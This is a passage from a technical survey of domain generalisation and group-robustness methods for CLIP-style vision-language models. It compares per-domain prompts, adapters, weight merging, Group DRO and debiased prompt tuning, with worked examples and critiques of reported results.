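Data from every domain trains $\theta_{\text{shared}}$, but only data from domain $d$ trains $\Delta_d$. The $\Delta$ for photographs can then rely on texture, and the one for sketches on outlines. The difficulty is that an unseen domain has no $\Delta$ of its own, so the method has to build one from the others.

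Training a separate prompt or adapter for each domain takes far fewer parameters than training a separate copy of the model. Five copies of the ViT-B/16 image encoder have about 430 million parameters, while five prompts of 16 vectors have 40,960. The text vectors from each prompt can also be stored, so an extra domain adds almost no computation when classifying an image. Adapters inside the image encoder add more because every image has to pass through them.

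### Who decides what counts as a domain

Most methods use the domain labels that come with the dataset. These labels may be missing, or may describe the wrong difference. TerraIncognita's labels give the camera's location, for example, but the difference between day and night may matter more. Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu (2025), in *Latent Domain Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, find domains by clustering instead. Their method, LDPF, works as follows:

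1. A small network turns CLIP's image vector into a domain feature. A classifier tries to name the object from this feature, and a gradient reversal layer trains the network to make that impossible. This is DANN with the roles of class and domain exchanged.
2. The k-means algorithm sorts the features into three clusters, or latent domains.
3. Each cluster trains eight prompt vectors of its own. All clusters share another four.
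4. For a test image, the method combines the three clusters' text vectors, giving more weight to clusters whose centres are closer to the image's domain feature.

LDPF averaged 78.9 per cent on OfficeHome, PACS, TerraIncognita and a reduced version of DomainNet, compared with 77.9 for CoOp and 74.1 for zero-shot CLIP. On OfficeHome, it scored 85.1 per cent with clusters and 84.5 with the dataset's own domain labels. The standard deviation over three runs was 0.3, so this is decent evidence that the method does not need human domain labels, but only weak evidence that clusters are better.

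### What each module learns

A domain's module can be a whole prompt or as little as one word. The prompt in *CoDoL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines 16 learned vectors for the class context and 16 for the domain context with the class name and the domain name, as in "dog cartoon". Only the domain name differs between domains. A small network shifts the domain vectors for each image, much as CoCoOp does. At test time, CoDoL computes class probabilities with each training domain's name and sums them across domains, so all training domains count equally.

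With CLIP ViT-B/16, CoDoL averaged 88.9 per cent over PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome and a group of digit datasets, compared with 84.4 for CoOp. Removing the small network lowered CoDoL's average to 86.8.

An experiment with only one training domain casts doubt on the role of domain information. CoDoL had no domains to separate, but it still beat CoOp by 1.9 points on PACS, about the same as its 1.8-point lead with three training domains. Without the small network that adapts the prompt to each image, CoDoL did worse than CoOp in this experiment on both PACS and VLCS. This adaptation therefore seems to explain much of the gain, at least on PACS.

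### Generating a prompt from test images

An early method avoided storing separate modules at all. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Prompt Learning for Efficiently Adapting CLIP to Unseen Domains*, trained a three-layer network $F$ to produce a prompt from a batch of $N$ images from the same domain:

$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} F(f(x_j))$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is CLIP's image vector. Averaging should cancel what is particular to each image and keep what the batch has in common. The method puts $p$ in front of every class name and leaves CLIP frozen. For an unseen domain, $F$ needs a batch of unlabelled test images, so the method is a form of test-time adaptation, which is an easier problem than strict domain generalisation.

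Zero-shot CLIP averaged 73.7 per cent accuracy across VLCS, PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. Domain Prompt Learning raised the average to 79.3 per cent according to the paper's abstract, or 79.6 per cent according to its detailed results. Most of the improvement came from TerraIncognita, where accuracy rose from 34.1 to 52.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other three datasets rose by between 1.2 and 2.0 points.

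A classifier trained on CLIP's frozen image features reached 77.3, only 2.3 points below the prompt. In a separate comparison, Domain Prompt Learning scored 77.2. Zhang, Gu and colleagues attribute this difference to half-precision arithmetic, which suggests that numerical details can affect the score as much as the choice of method.

### Weighting modules by similarity

LDPF sets the weight of latent domain $s$ with a softmax,

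$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(\cos(u, c_s)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(u, c_j)/\tau)},$$

where $u$ is the image's domain feature, $c_s$ is the centre of the cluster and $\tau$ is a temperature. The invented example below applies this rule to a sketch of a dog, with prompts trained on art, cartoons and photographs and $\tau = 0.2$.

| | Art | Cartoon | Photo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Similarity to the domain | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
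| Weight | 0.245 | 0.665 | 0.090 |
| Score for "dog" | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Score for "horse" | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The weighted score for "dog" is

$$0.245 \times 0.26 + 0.665 \times 0.29 + 0.090 \times 0.24 = 0.278,$$

and the same sum for "horse" gives 0.264, so the answer is correct. Equal weights would give 0.263 for "dog" and 0.270 for "horse", which is wrong. (LDPF averages the text vectors instead of the scores. The result is the same except that averaging also changes the vectors' lengths, which the cosine then corrects for.)

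Now suppose the photo prompt recognises the dog and the cartoon prompt doesn't, so their scores are swapped. The equal-weight scores stay the same, but the weighted scores become 0.249 for "dog" and 0.276 for "horse", so weighting makes the error worse. Weighting helps only if the domain that looks most similar also tends to have the most accurate prompt.

On OfficeHome, this hardly mattered. Similarity weights gave 85.13 per cent and equal weights 85.05.

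### Routing images to adapters

Ji, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Domain Adapters for Domain Generalization*, train a router to choose the weights. Unlike Mixture-of-Adapters, which routes patches without using domain labels, their method ties each adapter to a training domain:

1. Train one model with a standard bottleneck adapter and another with a small convolutional adapter. For each training domain, keep the type that does better there. Sketches get the bottleneck type and photographs the convolutional type.
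2. Put one adapter per training domain after the attention layer in the transformer blocks, and add their outputs using the router's softmax weights.
3. Train with the usual classification loss plus a second loss that teaches the router to name each image's domain.

With a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, this method raised accuracy from ERM's 86.2 per cent to 89.4 on PACS, from 47.3 to 50.3 on DomainNet, and by 9.3 points on TerraIncognita. However, it trains the whole network, because training only the adapters and the classifier lowered accuracy on PACS by 1.2 points. The results therefore provide little evidence about adapters in a frozen model.

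The adapters also slow the model down. Classification took 16.9 milliseconds with the plain network, 20.5 with three adapters per layer and 28.7 with five.

### Letting domain prompts guide fine-tuning

Li, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, use domain prompts as fixed experts while they train the image encoder. Their method, GuiDG, first splits each domain's images into two separate sets. It trains one CoOp prompt per domain on the first set, then freezes the prompts and trains the encoder on the second. The loss for an image $x$ with label $y$ is

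$$\sum_i w_i(x)\,\big(-\log p_i(y \mid x)\big),$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction using the prompt from domain $i$. A small attention module compares the image vector with each prompt's text vectors to set the weights $w_i$, and the same weights combine the scores at test time. As published, the softmax for these weights has no temperature, so with three experts no weight can exceed about 0.79 or fall below about 0.06.

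GuiDG's gain depends on the fine-tuning method it is added to. Averaged over the five usual datasets, it added 1.1 points to ERM with weights partly restored to the original CLIP, but only 0.3 to CLIPood. On DomainNet with full training data, it added nothing to CLIPood. It helped more when labels were scarce, raising the same ERM baseline from 82.7 to 85.2 per cent on OfficeHome with eight images per class.

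Li, Min and colleagues also claim a theoretical advantage for separate experts. They assume that the unseen domain is a mixture of the training domains, and compare upper bounds on the error there. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the part of the bound that depends on model size is

$$\sqrt{\frac{d_0}{N}} \quad\text{for one model, and}\quad \sum_i \pi'_i \sqrt{\frac{d_i}{n_i}} + \sqrt{\frac{\tilde d}{m}} \quad\text{for the experts.}$$

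Each $d$ is a VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. The single model has VC dimension $d_0$, expert $i$ has $d_i$, and the combined model has $\tilde d$. The single model trains on $N$ images, expert $i$ on $n_i$, and the combining step on $m$. Training domain $i$ makes up a proportion $\pi'_i$ of the unseen domain.

With three equal domains and half the images reserved for the combining step, each expert trains on $n_i = N/6$ images. The experts' first term is then smaller than the single model's if each expert has less than a sixth of the single model's capacity. A prompt easily meets this condition when the single model is a whole image encoder.

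But the same formula applies to one shared prompt trained on all the images. Its term would be $\sqrt{d_i/N}$, compared with $\sqrt{6d_i/N}$ for three separate prompts. The bound therefore favours small modules, and separate ones give a smaller bound only if they fit their own domains well enough to offset the larger term. The argument also depends on $\tilde d$ being small, but GuiDG trains the entire image encoder in the combining step. A smaller upper bound on the error also doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

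### Merging the weights

Combining predictions means keeping every module. Ding and colleagues instead train a full copy of CLIP's image encoder for each domain and merge the copies into one encoder of ordinary size:

1. Train each copy on its own domain, but borrow images from other domains when the copy classifies them with more than its average confidence on its own images.
2. Penalise a copy if its change from the original CLIP points against the average change.
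3. Average each copy's weights along its training run, discard the smallest changes, average the remaining ones across copies and add the result to the original CLIP.

The merged model averaged 79.0 per cent on the five datasets, compared with 75.6 for ERM. CLIPood is a closer comparison because it also averages weights during training. It scored 78.2 in the same results, so the merged model's advantage over training a single model is only 0.8 points.

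On TerraIncognita, the merged model scored only 54.8 per cent when the copies were trained strictly separately, without borrowed images, compared with 59.7 per cent for one ordinary model. Borrowing raised the score to 61.4 per cent, so the benefit there depended on partly undoing the separation. On OfficeHome, the strictly separate copies scored 85.9 per cent, already above ERM's 83.2 per cent, and borrowing raised that to 87.3 per cent.

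The experiments don't cover merging LoRA modules, which needs some care. Averaging the $A$ matrices and the $B$ matrices separately gives, for two domains,

$$\frac{B_1+B_2}{2}\cdot\frac{A_1+A_2}{2} = \frac{B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1}{4}.$$

The last two terms mix matrices that were never trained together. Averaging the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$ avoids this, and the result can still be added to the frozen weight matrix.

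### When an unseen domain is not a mixture

The mixture assumption has a consequence that anyone can check. If the test distribution is $\sum_i \pi'_i P_i$ and the labels follow the same rule everywhere, then any model $f$ has the test error

$$R'(f) = \sum_i \pi'_i R_i(f) \le \max_i R_i(f).$$

A model could then do no worse on the unseen domain than on its worst training domain, apart from sampling error. TerraIncognita almost certainly violates this. In tests by Teterwak and colleagues, a model also trained on the test locations beat ERM there by more than 50 points. ERM's accuracy on new images from its training locations is probably much closer to that model's score than to ERM's own score at the unseen locations.

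Combining modules could still work under a weaker assumption, namely that some weighting of the existing modules suits each new image. The router of Ji and colleagues illustrates how finding that weighting can fail. These are its average weights on PACS when each domain in turn was unseen:

| Unseen domain | Adapter with most weight | Second | Least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sketches | cartoon, 92% | art, 6% | photo, 2% |
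| Photographs | art, 83% | cartoon, 14% | sketch, 3% |
| Art | photo, 67% | cartoon, 29% | sketch, 4% |
| Cartoons | sketch, 45% | photo, 31% | art, 24% |

The router's choices look sensible, but its weights don't show whether a style is new. It assigned the cartoon adapter 92 per cent of the weight for unseen sketches, as much as the 91 or 92 per cent it assigned to the matching adapter for images from a training domain. Softmax weights must add up to one, so the router cannot reject all the adapters.

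A large accuracy gap between the combined prediction and the best single prediction for each image can also indicate failure. Li, Gholamzadeh Khoee and Yu found that at least one of LDPF's three prompts was right more often than LDPF's combined prediction, by 3.0 points on OfficeHome and 12.1 points on TerraIncognita. They suggest that one prompt may handle infrared night images well while the others fail, and that averaging then suppresses the correct answer. But any three prompts that make different mistakes would produce some gap, and no weighting rule could close it completely without knowing the labels.

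### Comparing with one shared module of equal size

Three prompts have three times as many parameters as one, and combining several predictions often improves accuracy even when the models have learned nothing specific to a domain. In their main experiments, none of these six papers compares its method with one shared module that has the same total number of parameters. The nearest comparisons are these:

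| Method | Nearest comparison | Accuracy (%) | Same size? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Domain Prompt Learning | Classifier on frozen features, four datasets | 77.3 → 79.6 | Not matched exactly |
| CoDoL | CoOp, four datasets | 84.4 → 88.9 | No |
| LDPF | Shared prompt vectors only, OfficeHome | 84.3 → 85.1 | No |
| Customized Domain Adapters | Same adapters without the domain loss, PACS | 88.9 → 89.4 | Yes, but still several adapters |
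| GuiDG | One prompt for all domains, equal weights for the experts, ImageNet variants | 66.8 → 67.6 | No |
| Merged encoders | ERM, five datasets | 75.6 → 79.0 | Only after merging |

The adapter comparison is the most informative. Of the 3.2-point gain over ERM on PACS, 2.7 points remained when the router wasn't trained to identify domains. Size alone doesn't seem to explain those 2.7 points either, because going from two adapters to three of the same type added at most 0.2. Hu and colleagues' group of LoRA modules did worse than a single module until they added penalties, which is further evidence against a simple size effect.

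GuiDG's results suggest that its gains come at least partly from combining models. With 16 images per class, it scored 1.7 points above the ERM baseline when the training domains were ImageNet and two of its variants. When Li, Min and colleagues instead split ImageNet at random into four artificial domains, the gain was 1.6 points. The test sets differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a gain of this size evidently didn't require real domain differences.

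A proper test would include two controls. One is a single larger module, such as a rank-6 LoRA in place of three rank-2 modules, or a 48-vector prompt in place of three 16-vector prompts. The prompt version is impossible with five domains, because 80 vectors exceed the 77 tokens that CLIP's text encoder accepts. The other control keeps the same number of modules and the same combining rule but assigns training images to modules at random. If the real domains do no better than the random groups, the gain doesn't come from domain-specific knowledge.

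## Reweighting groups to remove spurious correlations

When the problem is spurious correlations rather than unseen domains, the training data already contain every kind of image in the test set, but some kinds are rare. Group reweighting makes the rare kinds count for more during training.

In Waterbirds, each group pairs a type of bird with a background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the label is whether the person has blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Project-Probe-Aggregate*, list these group sizes for the training sets:

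| Dataset and label | Larger group | Smaller group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds, waterbird | 1,057 on water | 56 on land |
| Waterbirds, landbird | 3,498 on land | 184 on water |
| CelebA, blond | 22,880 women | 1,387 men |
| CelebA, not blond | 71,629 women | 66,874 men |

Ordinary prompt tuning can make a model more biased. Kim, Oh and Kwak (2025), in *GroupCoOp*, trained a CoOp prompt on CelebA with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. Average accuracy rose from 81.9 to 95.2 per cent, but worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0 to 44.3 per cent. On Waterbirds, prompt tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 36.6 to 63.4 per cent, still far below the average accuracy of 96.3 per cent.

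Accuracy estimates are least precise for the smallest test groups. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, so an accuracy of 90 per cent on them has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points.

### Group DRO

Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

$$\min_\theta \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained parameters and $R_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. One could take each gradient step on whichever group is currently worst, but training might then jump back and forth between groups. The usual algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and changes the weights gradually:

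$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_k q_k\, e^{\eta R_k}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \sum_g q_g \nabla R_g(\theta)$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move, and $\alpha$ is the ordinary learning rate.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, with $\eta = 0.5$. The update multiplies the first weight by $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$ and the second by $e^{0.6} \approx 1.822$. Dividing by the sum gives new weights of about 0.38 and 0.62. If the losses stayed the same, the weights would be 0.27 and 0.73 after a second step, and the first group would have less than one per cent of the weight after ten steps. Normally the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, which slows the shift.

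Group DRO protects against new mixtures of the training groups but not against new groups. This helps explain why it scored below ERM in DomainBed, where the test domain is never one of the training groups. Group DRO is also sensitive to wrong labels, because a few mislabelled images can keep a group's loss high, so the group keeps gaining weight even if the model has nothing more to learn from it.

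### Why the weights can stop mattering

Reweighting may fade once a model fits all its training data. Take a linear classifier and let $m_i$ be the margin of example $i$, which is positive if the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. When the margins are large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-m_i}$. Giving the example a weight $q_i$ then changes its loss to

$$q_i\, e^{-m_i} = e^{-(m_i - \ln q_i)}.$$

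A weight of 62, roughly the ratio of landbirds on land to waterbirds on land, therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by $\ln 62 \approx 4.1$. This matters when the margins are around 4 and much less when they are around 100. If the data are separable, meaning that some linear classifier gets every example right, gradient descent can always reduce the loss by increasing the margins further. Its direction tends to the maximum-margin solution,

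$$\max_{\lVert\theta\rVert = 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\, \theta^\top x_i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1 depending on the class. The weights don't appear in this expression.

For example, suppose one landbird is at $x=-1$, one waterbird is at $x=1$ with a weight of 62, and the classifier uses the sign of $wx+b$. For a given $w$, the exponential loss is lowest at $b = \tfrac12 \ln 62 \approx 2.06$, which puts the boundary at $x = -2.06/w$. At $w=4$, the boundary is at $-0.52$, about halfway from zero to the landbird. At $w=10$ it is at $-0.21$, and as $w$ grows it approaches zero, where it would be without the weight.

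Byrd and Lipton reported in 2019 that the effect of importance weights on neural networks shrinks as training goes on. Zhai and colleagues later extended the theory to generalised reweighting, in which the weights can change during training, as they do in Group DRO. The result describes the limit of unlimited training, but the weights can still matter in a run of ordinary length. In the example, the total loss is below 0.001 at $w=10$, but the boundary is still noticeably off centre.

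A large network can also memorise the few examples that carry the most weight. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, studied this by fine-tuning whole networks until the training loss was very low. They balanced the classes and not the groups, because class labels are always available, and compared three techniques:

- Upsampling draws examples from the smaller class more often.
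- Upweighting multiplies the smaller class's loss by the ratio of the class sizes.
- Subsetting discards examples from the larger class until the sizes match.

On CelebA and on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labeled toxic or not, upsampling and upweighting improved worst-group accuracy at first, but it then collapsed to no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe the models overfitted to the smallest group within the smaller class, which in CelebA is blond men. Stopping training early, at a well-chosen point, seemed to prevent the collapse.

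Subsetting avoided the problem on CelebA but hurt performance on Waterbirds, where equalizing the class sizes means discarding about 70 per cent of the landbirds. This leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. LaBonte and colleagues therefore proposed a mixture that discards part of the larger class and then upsamples the smaller one. On Waterbirds, they cut the ratio of landbirds to waterbirds from 3.3 to 2 before upsampling, and worst-group accuracy was 81.1 per cent, against 79.9 for upsampling alone. The mixture also did best on CivilComments.

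LaBonte and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy generally rose with model size when they used a suitable balancing technique, but stayed level or fell when they used an unsuitable one or none. They didn't test prompts, adapters or LoRA.

### Whether a small module keeps the weights effective

Reweighting may affect training for longer in a prompt or a linear probe, for the same reason as the IRMv1 and V-REx penalties. If the module can't fit every training image, the margins can't grow without limit, and the group weights continue to influence which errors the model makes. This is a reasonable inference from the theory, but none of the experiments below isolates this effect.

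A linear probe on CLIP features may be too small to fit every training image in Waterbirds or CelebA. The ResNet-50 version of CLIP represents each image with 1,024 numbers, and a linear classifier on 1,024 features can usually fit random labels for only about 2,000 images. Waterbirds has 4,795 training images and CelebA has 162,770. But real labels are much easier to fit than random ones, so a probe might still fit all of Waterbirds.

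The most favourable evidence comes from an ablation by Phan, Wilson and Lei (2024), in *Controllable Prompt Tuning For Balancing Group Distributional Robustness*. They compared ERM with training that weights every group equally on MetaShift, a dataset of cats and dogs with misleading backgrounds. Equal weights raised worst-group accuracy only from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent when they trained a whole ResNet-50, but from 65.0 to 74.7 per cent when they trained 47,000 prompt parameters in a frozen vision transformer. This pattern fits the inference, but the two experiments used different pretrained networks. Their own adaptive weights also raised the whole ResNet-50 to 76.9 per cent, so a large network can respond to reweighting.

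Their results for CLIP on Waterbirds point the other way:

| CLIP version | What was trained | Trained parameters | ERM, worst group (%) | Group DRO, worst group (%) | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | Projection layers | 14,789,632 | 54.4 | 73.7 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Text prompt | 8,192 | 64.6 | 76.7 | 12.1 |
| ViT-L/14 | Projection layers | 786,432 | 58.1 | 90.8 | 32.7 |
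| ViT-L/14 | Text prompt | 12,288 | 84.3 | 90.5 | 6.2 |

Group DRO clearly helps a text prompt, but its gain was larger when more parameters were trained. The comparison is imperfect because Phan and colleagues ran the prompt experiments themselves and took the other results from earlier papers. The prompts also started from better ERM scores, which left less room for improvement.

Zhu and colleagues applied their method, which corrects for group size, to a linear layer, a two-layer network and the whole of CLIP's ResNet-50. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.3, 83.4 and 83.7 per cent respectively, so capacity made almost no difference. But they kept the model from the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, and this form of early stopping may have prevented the correction from fading. Small modules may prevent the same problem, in which case they add little for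 anyone who already stops early.

A proper test would start from one pretrained model and train a prompt, LoRA at several ranks, and all the weights, each with and without reweighting. Training would have to continue well after the versions with the most trainable parameters fit all the training data. If the inference is right, the gain from reweighting would then shrink under full fine-tuning but persist under prompt tuning.

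There is also evidence that small modules make the original problem worse. *Curriculum Debiasing* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that parameter-efficient fine-tuning slows learning on unbiased examples, while learning stays fast on biased ones, where the spurious cue gives the right answer, such as waterbirds on water. The model overfits to the biased examples and does badly once the correlation no longer holds. The paper proposes a curriculum, which controls the order of the training examples, and reports that it roughly doubled the speed of learning on unbiased examples and improved performance under distribution shift by 8.0 per cent over the original parameter-efficient methods.

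This is consistent with the inference about reweighting. A module with little capacity may first learn the spurious pattern, which explains most of the data, and fail to fit the exceptions. ERM would then be more biased with a small module than with a large one, but the exceptions would still have enough loss for reweighting to have an effect. A small module doesn't protect against spurious correlations, so its worst-group accuracy should be checked when it is trained with ERM.

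### Balancing groups with known labels

Phan and colleagues' method, Controllable Prompt Tuning, requires a group label for every training image. It is meant to correct Group DRO's tendency to concentrate on one group at the expense of the rest. At each step, it computes the gradient of every group's loss and looks for a weighted combination of them that makes the losses more equal. It measures equality by the entropy of

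$$p_g = \frac{e^{R_g}}{\sum_k e^{R_k}},$$

which is highest when all groups have the same loss. The combination must not raise the loss of the worst group, and there is a limit on how much it can raise the others. With four groups, finding the weights is a small linear programme that takes little time. Once the losses are nearly equal, the method simply averages the gradients.

The word "controllable" refers to a vector $c$ that multiplies the group losses before the balancing. Doubling one entry pushes that group's loss down to about half that of the other groups. After one epoch on CelebA, doubling the entry for blond men raised accuracy on that group from 91.7 to 95.6 per cent, while accuracy on one of the large groups fell from 93.4 to 91.1 per cent. Each choice of $c$ needs its own training run, so Phan and colleagues used prompts to reduce the compute and storage each run requires.

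With 94,000 prompt parameters in a frozen vision transformer, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.5 per cent on Waterbirds and 92.0 on CelebA, compared with 64.4 and 58.3 for ERM. Most of these gains may not require the new balancing scheme. On Waterbirds with a CLIP ResNet-50 and 8,192 parameters, the method scored 79.8, compared with 76.7 for Group DRO and 64.6 for ERM, so Group DRO alone accounted for 12.1 of the 15.2 points gained over ERM. With the larger ViT-L/14, it accounted for 6.2 of 7.6.

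### Finding the groups without labelling the training set

Few real datasets come with group labels. A common way to infer them, described in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026), is to train a biased ERM model and use its predictions or confidence. CLIP makes other approaches possible because its features and text encoder already contain information about backgrounds and gender.

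Kim and colleagues' GroupCoOp requires a validation set with group labels. It trains a linear classifier on part of that set to recognise the spurious attribute from CLIP's image vectors, and uses the rest to choose a confidence threshold. Each training image gets the predicted attribute if the classifier is confident enough and a random one otherwise. The method then learns a separate prompt of four vectors for each group, using batches with equal numbers from every group. It assigns a new image the class of the best-matching group.

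*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP to infer each image's background by comparing the image with descriptions such as "a photo of a bird in a forest" and "a photo of a bird on water" and choosing the better match. With CLIP's ResNet-50, the inferred background was correct for 68.1 per cent of images in the hardest Waterbirds group, and the inferred gender was correct for 95.8 per cent in the hardest CelebA group. The method still requires knowing in advance that the background or the gender is the problem.

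Every image in group $g$ then gets a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{N_g} \exp\big[\eta\,(1 - \bar p_g)\big],$$

where $N_g$ is the size of the group and $\bar p_g$ is the average probability that the model gives to the correct class there. The method scales the weights so that each class has the same total, and smooths them over time. The first factor balances the group sizes and the second adds weight to groups with many errors. Unlike in Group DRO, the extra weight doesn't build up from step to step. The second factor always lies between 1 and $e^\eta$, so a group with a few hopelessly mislabelled images can't take over the training.

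*Project-Probe-Aggregate* finds the groups through the errors of a deliberately biased classifier:

1. Collect CLIP's text vectors for the class names in a matrix $Z$, and remove those directions from every image vector $x$ by computing $\big(I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z\big)x$. A linear classifier trained on what is left has less information about the bird and has to rely more on the background.
2. Split each class into the images that this classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. The second set should contain most of the minority group.
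3. Train a new linear classifier to predict these groups from the full image vectors. During training, add $\tau \ln \beta_g$ to the score of group $g$, where $\beta_g$ is the group's share of the data and $\tau$ is close to 1. This handicaps small groups, so the classifier has to learn higher scores for them. Remove the handicap afterwards.
4. Add the weight vectors of the groups in each class, which leaves an ordinary linear classifier with one vector per class.

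The first step identifies the minority imperfectly. On Waterbirds, it selected 80.4 per cent of the images in the worst group, but only 44.3 per cent of the images it selected belonged to that group. Still, worst-group accuracy reached 84.3 per cent, compared with 86.8 per cent when Zhu and colleagues used the true group labels. Omitting the projection lowered worst-group accuracy only from 84.3 to 81.6 per cent on Waterbirds, but from 91.1 to 70.0 per cent on CelebA.

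Zhu and colleagues' proof that adding the groups' scores is optimal for accuracy averaged over groups contains an error, because it treats $e^{h}$ as proportional to $h$, where $h$ is a score. The optimal rule adds the groups' probabilities after correcting for group size, which can give a different answer. If the two groups of one class have corrected probabilities of 0.60 and 0.01, and those of the other have 0.20 and 0.19, adding probabilities favours the first class while adding their logarithms favours the second. The two rules agree when each group's score is the sum of a bird term and a background term, because both classes then have the same background terms in their totals, and these cancel. That may be why the method works well despite the error.

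The next table compares the methods on CLIP's ResNet-50. Each cell gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, first for the same paper's ERM baseline and then for the method. Figures marked with an asterisk are derived from the number and length of the prompts.

| Method | Trained parameters | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controllable Prompt Tuning | 8,192 | Training and validation | 64.6 → 79.8 | – |
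| GroupCoOp | 4,096 | Validation | 63.4 → 84.9 | 44.3 → 90.3 |
| Debiased Prompt Tuning | 3,072 or 6,144* | None | 49.1 → 81.2 | 32.2 → 90.0 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate, linear | 4,096 | Validation | 7.9 → 84.3 | 11.9 → 91.1 |
| Project-Probe-Aggregate, prompts | 32,768* | Validation | 61.7 → 83.0 | 35.0 → 90.0 |

Kim and colleagues' count looks too low, since four prompts of four 512-number vectors would total 8,192 numbers. Both figures are tiny compared with the network's 25.6 million weights.

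The ERM baselines vary too much to rank the methods by their gains. Zhu and colleagues reported a score of 7.9 per cent for an ERM linear probe on Waterbirds, while Kim and colleagues reported 61.2 per cent with the same CLIP model. The gain from *Project-Probe-Aggregate* falls from 76 points to 23 when measured against the second figure. The final scores are closer together, and on CelebA they all lie within one standard error of each other.

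Jiang and colleagues also applied Group DRO to the prompts, using true group labels. Group DRO reached 83.7 per cent on Waterbirds and 88.5 per cent on CelebA, compared with 81.2 and 90.0 per cent for their own method. The classical objective therefore transfers well to prompts when group labels are available, and the main benefit of the newer methods is that they don't need them.

Poor group labels can remove the benefit altogether. Kim and colleagues tried grouping the training images by whether zero-shot CLIP classified the bird correctly. GroupCoOp then scored 63.9 per cent on Waterbirds, about the same as an ordinary CoOp prompt. With true group labels, it scored 86.1. Clustering the image vectors to form the groups raised the score only to 65.1. Labels from CLIP are probably more useful when they come from prompts about the background, as in Jiang and colleagues' method, than when they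 depend on errors about the bird. All of these uses of the text encoder also assume that CLIP represents the subject well, which Zhu and colleagues suggest may not be true for X-ray diagnosis.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues proposed a much simpler method in 2022. They trained a whole network with ERM, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. Phan and colleagues list results for this method with an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50, which scores 92.9 per cent on the worst group in Waterbirds and 88.3 per cent on the worst in CelebA. ERM scores 70.0 and 45.0 per cent on the same groups, and fully trained Group DRO scores 86.7 and 86.3 per cent. The ERM network had evidently learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background.

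The method looks much worse on frozen CLIP features. Kim and colleagues report between 54.2 and 66.1 per cent on Waterbirds with the ResNet-50, depending on whether they balanced the groups by upsampling or discarding images. They suggest that last-layer retraining needs features already tuned to the dataset.

Their own ablation makes this hard to accept. It includes an ordinary linear probe on the same frozen features, which scored 61.2 per cent on Waterbirds and 44.6 per cent on CelebA without group upsampling, and 81.3 and 88.1 per cent with it. A linear layer on frozen features can therefore achieve good worst-group accuracy, and the poor results for last-layer retraining probably come from details such as the training data, the group labels or the learning rate.

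The probe also shows how little the prompts contributed. Starting from the upsampled probe, Kim and colleagues first made it predict groups instead of classes and then replaced it with prompts:

| Trained with group upsampling | Waterbirds (%) | CelebA (%) | Living-17 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, predicts classes | 81.3 | 88.1 | 69.3 |
| Linear probe, predicts groups | 84.7 | 90.0 | 75.3 |
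| Prompts, predict groups | 84.9 | 90.3 | 76.0 |

Living-17 has 17 classes of animal, each with four subgroups. Predicting groups helped on all three datasets, while replacing the probe with prompts added less than a point on each. Prompts may help more when data are scarce. With 5 per cent of the Waterbirds training set, which left three images in the smallest group, prompts scored 67.7 and the probe 64.2. But the probe's standard deviation was 5.3 points, so even this difference is uncertain.

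A robust prompt or adapter therefore has to beat a group-balanced linear probe as its baseline. For two classes, the probe trains only 2,048 weights and can reuse stored image vectors without rerunning either encoder. If it falls well short of the target, different features may help more than a more elaborate objective. On Waterbirds, the frozen CLIP ResNet-50 reached at most 86.8 per cent in these experiments, even with true group labels, whereas the fully trained ResNet-50 with a new last layer reached 92.9 per cent.

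## Flat minima, weight averaging and staying close to the pretrained weights

Flat-minimum search, weight averaging and penalties for moving away from the pretrained model need no group or domain labels, unlike group reweighting, which depends on knowing or guessing which groups exist. They can therefore be added to almost any training run. Researchers developed most of these methods for full fine-tuning, and some work differently when only a prompt or a low-rank update is trained.

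### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Ordinary training looks for weights $w$ with a low loss $L(w)$. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues published in 2021, looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert \le \rho} L(w+\varepsilon)$$

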